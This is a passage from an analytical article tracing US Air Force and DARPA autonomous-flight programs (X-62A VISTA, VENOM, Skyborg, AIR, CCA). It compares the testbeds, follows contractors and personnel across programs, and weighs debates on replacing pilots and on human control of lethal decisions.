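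HAVE HEAT is progress on the sensor problem, but an intercept is easier than a dogfight because the agent only has to find an aircraft and get into position. In a dogfight, it would also have to track an opponent that is fighting back through a series of hard turns. Lockheed, which made both the pod and the agent, did not say how many attempts failed or how the T-38 maneuvered. The Air Force separately confirmed that the agent used live infrared data.

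An earlier project, Have Remy, tested missile evasion. In late 2025 the X-62A received simulated warnings of a surface-to-air missile, and its agent took evasive action without help from the pilot. Students at the Test Pilot School flew more than 100 test points, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*, and engineers could update the agent within hours. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes the AI as having detected the missile, but the warning was simulated, so the tests did not show whether the agent could detect a threat.

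The school is adding a radar, RTX's PhantomStrike, along with more computing power and modern data links. Kohler expected installation, ground tests and a few flights by the end of 2026, with more demanding tests from early 2027. Radar would give agents a second source of information about a target, and their designers would have to handle cases where the two sensors' data conflict.

### VENOM: putting agents in standard F-16s

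There is only one X-62A, so it cannot show how two AI-controlled fighters would work together in the air. VENOM is meant to provide more testbeds. The project is converting six F-16Cs at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026).

Its autonomy kit includes an automatic throttle. A computer already moves an F-16's control surfaces, but an agent also needs to control the engine's thrust. The kit's interface connects the agent to the flight controls and mission systems, and a switch lets the pilot change between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) stresses that the engineers did this without changing the jet's core software. That should help keep the test aircraft similar to the operational fleet and probably reduces how much existing software engineers have to retest.

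Engineers prepared the agents in simulations that began with one-on-one fights in 2024 and had reached two-on-two by April 2025, both within and beyond visual range. They could run one scenario 1,000 times and study how the agent's decisions varied. They also planned tests in an F-16 simulator to make sure that no command from the agent could take the jet past its limits. In King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, Maj. Trent McMullen, who worked on the program, said the aim was to confirm that such commands could not break the aircraft or the pilot.

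The first three F-16s arrived in April 2024 and the last on April 1, 2025. At that point the team hoped to have a converted jet ready for testing by around October 2025, 18 months after the first arrivals. Shephard's *USAF's F-16 to fly pilotless for first time in 2025* also reported a plan to fly that year, though its headline wrongly called the flight pilotless; a pilot always stays aboard. The first flight took place in June 2026, 26 months after the first jets arrived. Neither DARPA nor the Air Force explained the delay when announcing the flight.

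The Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* reports that pilots used the June flights to check that the modified aircraft worked safely, and that an agent took control in the air in July. According to Aerospace America, a test pilot took off, gave control to the agent and took over again for the landing. The official announcements mention no opponent, real or simulated. Like Skyborg's first flights, the July flight mainly showed that the equipment worked.

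### How the two testbeds compare

| | X-62A VISTA | VENOM |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One | Six planned |
| Aircraft | Heavily modified two-seat research jet | Standard F-16Cs with an added kit |
| Protection from agent errors | Over 200 monitored limits, in use since the 1990s, and safety pilots | Limits on the agent's commands and a pilot who can switch it off |
| Sensors | Infrared pod flown in 2026; radar due next | The F-16's own mission systems |
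| Announced tests with agents | Dogfights, combat beyond visual range, missile evasion and intercepts | Control of the aircraft in flight |

The Air Force treats the X-62A and the VENOM F-16s as complementary. Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing of autonomy*, calls the X-62A a "developmental testing sandbox", while VENOM tests autonomy in operational environments. An engineer with a new, unpredictable agent would have good reason to fly it first on the X-62A, which has a long-proven safety system. VENOM is better for learning how an agent works with the equipment an ordinary fighter carries. Depending on the version of the F-16, this may include radar, an infrared sensor, a radar warning receiver and electronic warfare systems.

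Their costs are harder to compare. Kohler reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory invested millions of dollars in modifying the X-62A, and Search puts the total investment behind ACE's progress at tens of millions. Search argues that this one-off design takes too much money and time to be a model for a fleet of more than a thousand CCA drones. VENOM's kit ought to be cheaper to reproduce because it goes into a common fighter, but this is only a reasonable guess without a price per converted jet.

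### What DARPA wants from VENOM next

VENOM's main user will be Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the DARPA program that follows ACE. AIR aims to develop agents for combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each mission. AACO's agents had already fought beyond visual range in December 2022, but each flew alone against one simulated opponent. AIR adds teamwork between aircraft and information from real sensors. DefenseScoop's *DARPA calling for AI reinforcements to bolster US air combat capability* (2022) reported that DARPA's request for proposals also called for agents that could work with electronic warfare and weapons.

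DARPA's *AIR* requires researchers to build fast, accurate simulations that represent uncertainty and improve as more data comes in. It also requires them to develop agents that can make tactical decisions across several aircraft in real time, despite incomplete information and possible enemy deception. Simulating uncertainty matters because an agent trained with perfect information may learn tactics that fail once a sensor loses its target.

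VENOM lets AIR's researchers compare those simulations with real flights and test several agents in the air. DARPA hopes this will lead to human pilots directing teams of uncrewed aircraft, including CCA. The agency plans to demonstrate the agents on crewed F-16s first and then move them to an uncrewed combat aircraft. Valpiani, who managed AIR until July 2026, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI would perform and how much people could trust it in a real war.

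His successor, Lt. Col. Patrick Highland, told Shephard that testing would progress from single aircraft to several flying together (*AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*). DARPA and the Air Force do not appear to have announced any further VENOM flights by early December 2026.

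## Were these programs one path towards AI combat pilots?

The VENOM flights of 2026 completed what looks like a natural sequence, in which AI agents learned to dogfight in simulation, flew the X-62A, moved on to ordinary F-16s and would one day fly CCA drones in war. Only some accounts include Skyborg in this sequence.

### Who describes a single path

When DARPA announced the VENOM flights in July 2026, it presented them as building on ACE's work with the X-62A and as preparation for AIR, whose results would serve CCA. James Valpiani, who had led the Test Pilot School before managing AIR, said the converted F-16s allowed "an efficient pipeline for developing dominant AI for aerial combat". Frank Kendall, Air Force secretary at the time of the first live dogfights, said in Kohler's 2024 release that the X-62A had broken "one of the most significant barriers in combat aviation". He described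 smaller, cheaper AI-controlled drones as the way forward. Neither man mentioned Skyborg in these statements.

Press coverage of the VENOM flights mostly repeated DARPA's account. The Aviationist described a progression from the X-62A to VENOM and then to CCA, and Svan, writing in Stars and Stripes, described much the same one. The first dogfight with a crewed F-16 took place in September 2023, but Svan dated it to April 2024, probably because officials announced it then.

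Other reporters connect Skyborg to this path. In 2021 The War Zone's *Highly Modified Air Force Test Pilot School F-16 Is Now An X-Plane* suggested that Skyborg's "computer brain" might spread from drone wingmen to fully autonomous combat aircraft. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Begins Upgrade Program to Expand Autonomy Testing* (2025) says the jet received its X-62A designation in preparation for Skyborg tests. According to The War Zone's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Solves Air Combat ‘Challenge Problem’ While Under AI Control*, the Air Force called Skyborg one of several "technology feeders" for CCA, along with Boeing's MQ-28A Ghost Bat drone. That term suggests that several efforts supplied one program, which is a looser connection than a single path.

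### From the X-62A to a drone

The best evidence for a path that includes Skyborg comes from AACO, a team at the Air Force Research Laboratory. On July 25, 2023, AACO's agents flew a Kratos XQ-58A Valkyrie drone for three hours near Eglin Air Force Base. According to the laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* (2023), this was the first time its machine-learned agents had flown that type of drone.

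The agents first trained for millions of simulated hours in AFSIM, a military simulation program, and then flew ten sorties on the X-62A. Engineers then tested them with the Valkyrie drone's hardware connected to a simulation, and ran further tests on the ground, before letting them fly the drone.

Bill Gray of the Test Pilot School said in a laboratory video quoted by The War Zone that the work had to start in simulation because a neural network needs millions of training runs and an hour of F-16 flight costs tens of thousands of dollars. Maj. Ross Elder, another test pilot, called the process "the road to future capabilities".

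The laboratory said the Valkyrie flight built on four years of partnership that began with Skyborg and a related program of aircraft experiments. So there was a path from simulation through the X-62A to a drone. But AACO was separate from ACE, so the flight is not evidence that ACE's dogfighting agents moved to a drone.

It is also uncertain what the agents did in the air. Col. Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said they had solved a "tactically relevant" problem, but the Air Force did not describe it. Three hours of controlled flight is good evidence that the safety arrangements worked on a drone, but much weaker evidence of skill in combat.

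Hamilton's prediction about CCA exists in two versions. DefenseScoop's *Air Force flight tests AI agents with Valkyrie drone* quotes him as saying that the skills such agents learned would be "immediately transferrable to the CCA program". The release now on the Edwards Air Force Base website has "other autonomy programs" instead. The Air Force gave no reason for the difference, but it may have wanted to avoid promising a particular use. In both versions, Hamilton was talking about agents that developers had not yet built.

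### The people and companies in common

Several people worked on more than one of these programs. Terry Wilson managed AACO at the time of the Valkyrie flight and is now deputy program manager for both VENOM and AIR. Elder became VENOM's developmental testing lead. These moves connect the laboratory's work with DARPA's more directly than the official history of ACE and VENOM suggests.

The programs were also connected through APL, the Johns Hopkins laboratory that ran the AlphaDogfight Trials. In a 2022 author biography, DeMay and colleagues list Edward White, an APL engineer, as technical lead for Skyborg and acting principal investigator for ACE. He probably led the technical work only on APL's share of each program, since other organizations ran the programs. According to Host, APL had also given Heron Systems its small Skyborg subcontract.

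White held both roles at once, so his case is better evidence that Skyborg and ACE drew on the same experts than that one program followed the other. The field is small, and a laboratory with experience testing combat autonomy was likely to get work from both sponsors.

The link from ACE to VENOM is firmer, because VENOM's F-16s carry the kit that ACE's contractors built.

Shield AI is the clearest commercial link between the simulated contest and CCA. Shield AI (2021) announced its purchase of Heron in July of that year. The agent that flew Kendall in 2024 was a "direct descendant" of the one that won the AlphaDogfight Trials, according to a DefenseScoop article reposted by Shield AI (2024). In February 2026, the company's Hivemind software flew a CCA prototype for the first time (Shield AI, *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft*, 2026).

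Shield AI's history does not establish that Heron's dogfighting agent now flies CCA drones. The company had earlier flown its own software on small quadcopters, and The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024) describes its approach as a mixture of traditional hand-designed methods and reinforcement learning. It is unclear how much Heron's work contributed to Hivemind. The announcement of the company's CCA production contract in June 2026 does not mention Heron or how much of the software is learned.

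### Did an ACE agent ever run on Skyborg's software?

There appears to be no public record of anyone adding ACE's learned tactics to Skyborg's modular ACS, which would have been an obvious step if the two programs had formed one technical path.

The closest connection is the X-62A. In 2022 the Air Force Research Laboratory said the aircraft could host behaviors from Skyborg's system and from other developers. Niemiec said both Skyborg and ACE could use it to test risky maneuvers. He hoped to have the X-62A flying beside a drone by that fall, with both running autonomy software.

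The X-62A's System for Autonomous Control of Simulation (SACS) is separate from Skyborg's ACS, despite the similar name. Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight* (October 2022) reported that Skyborg required SACS and that engineers planned to finish integrating it in November. When ACE's agents flew the aircraft in December, they therefore used equipment installed partly for Skyborg, but they did not need Skyborg's own software.

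The lack of a public record of a test joining Skyborg and ACE is only moderate evidence that none took place, because the Air Force has disclosed few details of its software and some of this work is classified. But officials had good reason to publicize such a test, because both programs were well known. On present evidence, Skyborg and ACE shared a test aircraft and some people, but there is no sign they shared an agent.

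### The order of events

Skyborg and ACE had different sponsors. Skyborg worked on portable software, while ACE worked on learned tactics and pilots' trust. Their dates also fit programs run in parallel better than one following the other.

| Date | ACE and VENOM | Air Force drones |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Heron's agent beats a pilot in simulation | |
| April 2021 | | Skyborg's ACS first flies a drone |
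| August 2022 | | Skyborg is declared ready to hand over to CCA |
| December 2022 | ACE's agents first fly the X-62A | |
| July 2023 | | AACO's agents fly the Valkyrie |
| September 2023 | An ACE agent dogfights a crewed F-16 | |
| February 2026 | | Shield AI's software first flies a CCA prototype |
| June 2026 | Pilots check the modified VENOM F-16s in flight | CCA production contracts |
| July 2026 | An agent flies a VENOM F-16 | |
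| November 2026 | | CCA drones practice tactics in formation |

Gen. Dale White called Skyborg a foundation for CCA four months before any ACE agent flew a real aircraft, so Skyborg's contribution to CCA did not come through ACE. VENOM cannot have been a necessary step either, because the Air Force ordered CCA drones and their software before it announced that an agent had flown a VENOM F-16.

DARPA planned to develop teams of agents for combat beyond visual range on VENOM's F-16s before moving them to drones, but CCA has already done part of this work. By November 2026, Shield AI's software had flown CCA drones together and carried out tactics for this kind of combat, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). AIR may still produce better agents, particularly for fights in which sensors fail or the enemy uses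 deception. Those agents would improve CCA after it had entered production.

### Who supplies CCA's software?

On June 17, 2026, the Air Force awarded production contracts for two drones, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. It separately bought the software for flying their missions. The Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies that can compete for the software work over six years: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI.

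Only Anduril, Collins and Shield AI received money for the first of two six-month rounds of competition. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, but it can buy licenses from any of the six throughout the contract. It will pay the full license fee only if the software gives operators the combat capability they need.

All six must follow the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a government-owned design for separating mission software from the aircraft. This lets the Air Force move software between drones or replace one company's product with another's. The Air Force announced in February 2026 that it had validated the approach. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026) describes a test in which a prototype of Anduril's drone used both Shield AI's software and Anduril's own during a single flight.

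Skyborg also aimed to separate software from airframes, and this is where its influence on CCA is most plausible. But Skyborg built one core system to fly many aircraft, whereas CCA lets several companies' systems compete on the same aircraft. Scott's *X-62 set to fly in support of Skyborg autonomy development* names Leidos as the developer of Skyborg's system, but Leidos is not among CCA's six suppliers. Some of Skyborg's code may survive elsewhere. In another test, an MQ-20 Avenger switched between Hivemind and a government-owned program that The Aviationist does not identify. The same type of drone flew Skyborg's software in 2021.

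Some companies also connect CCA to ACE. Shield AI inherited Heron's team, and Lockheed Martin competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials and designed the X-62A's autonomy equipment. But Anduril and Collins, which received two of the three funded awards, were not among the eight AlphaDogfight teams or the suppliers of ACE's first flying agents, so a company could evidently become a leading CCA supplier without either role.

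In its June announcement, the Air Force credited "decades of responsible, semi-autonomous flight development" and did not name Skyborg, ACE or VENOM. In 2022, however, officials involved in Skyborg had said that its software and lessons would pass to CCA.

### Kendall's flight and the promise of 2020

Kendall made his best-known case for AI pilots after riding in the X-62A on May 2, 2024. Hatch and Kozaitis confirm the date in *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*. Copp (2024) reported in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* that Shield AI's opponent was a crewed F-16 and that the two aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other. The X-62A flew at more than 550 miles an hour, and its turns subjected Kendall to five times the force of gravity. A safety pilot sat behind him throughout the flight, which lasted about an hour.

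After the flight, Kendall said he had seen enough to trust the still-developing AI to decide whether to launch weapons. One flight was limited evidence for that, and it tested maneuvering against another fighter, which is a different task from identifying a target and judging whether an attack is lawful. Kendall also led the service that wanted to buy the drones, and Copp reported that Kendall had gone to Edwards partly to show confidence in public. His reaction adds little to ACE's attempts to measure pilots' trust.

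The flight took place within the deadline that Mark Esper, then defense secretary, had set soon after the AlphaDogfight finals. DeMay and colleagues cite a Breaking Defense report of September 9, 2020, headlined "AI to fly in dogfight tests by 2024: SecDef". ACE had already met the deadline in September 2023, when its agents fought a crewed F-16. DARPA's decision to skip tests on subscale aircraft probably helped. But the deadline was for tests, so ACE could meet it without showing that an agent could win consistently or find an enemy with its own sensors.

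### Will AI replace the pilots?

Officials have consistently described the goal as a team of humans and AI. Casem wrote in 2021 that Skyborg "will not replace human pilots", and DeMay and colleagues said the same of the work behind the AlphaDogfight Trials. In June 2026, Shield AI described its task for CCA as getting several autonomous aircraft to work together "under human supervision".

In May 2024, Copp wrote that the pilots at Edwards knew they might be "training their replacements" or helping to create an air force that needed fewer of them. She did not attribute this view to any pilot by name.

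The two sides partly mean different things by "replace". A CCA drone has no cockpit, so software does the flying that a pilot would do in a fighter. Shield AI says that Hivemind "assumes the role of a human pilot or operator". Officials mean that people will still fly other aircraft and direct the drones. The Air Force's 2023 plan, as The War Zone explained it, assigned two drones to each of 500 crewed fighters. This would not by itself remove any pilots, but software would fly 1,000 of the 1,500 aircraft, or two-thirds of the combined force.

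Whether the Air Force eventually needs fewer pilots will depend on whether it buys drones in addition to fighters or in place of them. Cost is a reason to replace fighters, especially if the agents improve. DeMay and colleagues predict autonomous systems that "outthink, outmaneuver, and outperform conventional manned forces", but say in the next sentence that these systems will not replace humans. That second claim is better read as a statement of policy than as a limit on the technology. If the systems do outperform manned forces, keeping people in fighters will be harder to justify on performance alone.

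Lt. Col. Joe Gagnon, who commanded one of VENOM's test squadrons, said in 2024 that the program's F-16s would never fly without a human component, The Aviationist reports. That assurance doesn't settle whether these programs were one path towards AI combat pilots, because a drone in combat has nobody aboard to take over.

### Who decides to fire?

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, objects to "ceding life-and-death decisions to sensors and software". Copp quoted its warning alongside Kendall's remarks in May 2024, and reported that arms-control experts and humanitarian groups wanted tighter restrictions because they feared a weapon might kill people without any further human decision.

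Kendall replied that there would always be human oversight when weapons were used. This is hard to reconcile with his willingness to let the AI decide whether to launch them, unless "oversight" doesn't require a human to approve each shot. A commander might authorize a type of target in advance and keep the power to call off an attack. Kendall could reasonably call that oversight, but software would still choose the particular target and moment, which is what the Red Cross objects to.

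He also argued that it was "a security risk not to have" AI-controlled aircraft. Pilots at Edwards told Copp that they would not want to face an enemy that had such aircraft if the United States did not. This is a serious argument for developing the aircraft, but it does not follow that the software should decide when to kill, since a drone could maneuver by itself and still need a person's permission to fire.

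If an enemy jams the radio link, a drone that must wait for human permission may be unable to shoot. Letting it act alone avoids this problem, but it may then attack the wrong target with nobody able to stop it. The Skyborg plan included a menu of responses to a lost link, but the Air Force did not publicly explain how people would stay responsible for lethal decisions during such a loss.

This question has become practical now that CCA drones can launch air-to-air missiles. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported on December 2 that a prototype of General Atomics' drone had fired an AIM-120, which is designed for use beyond visual range.
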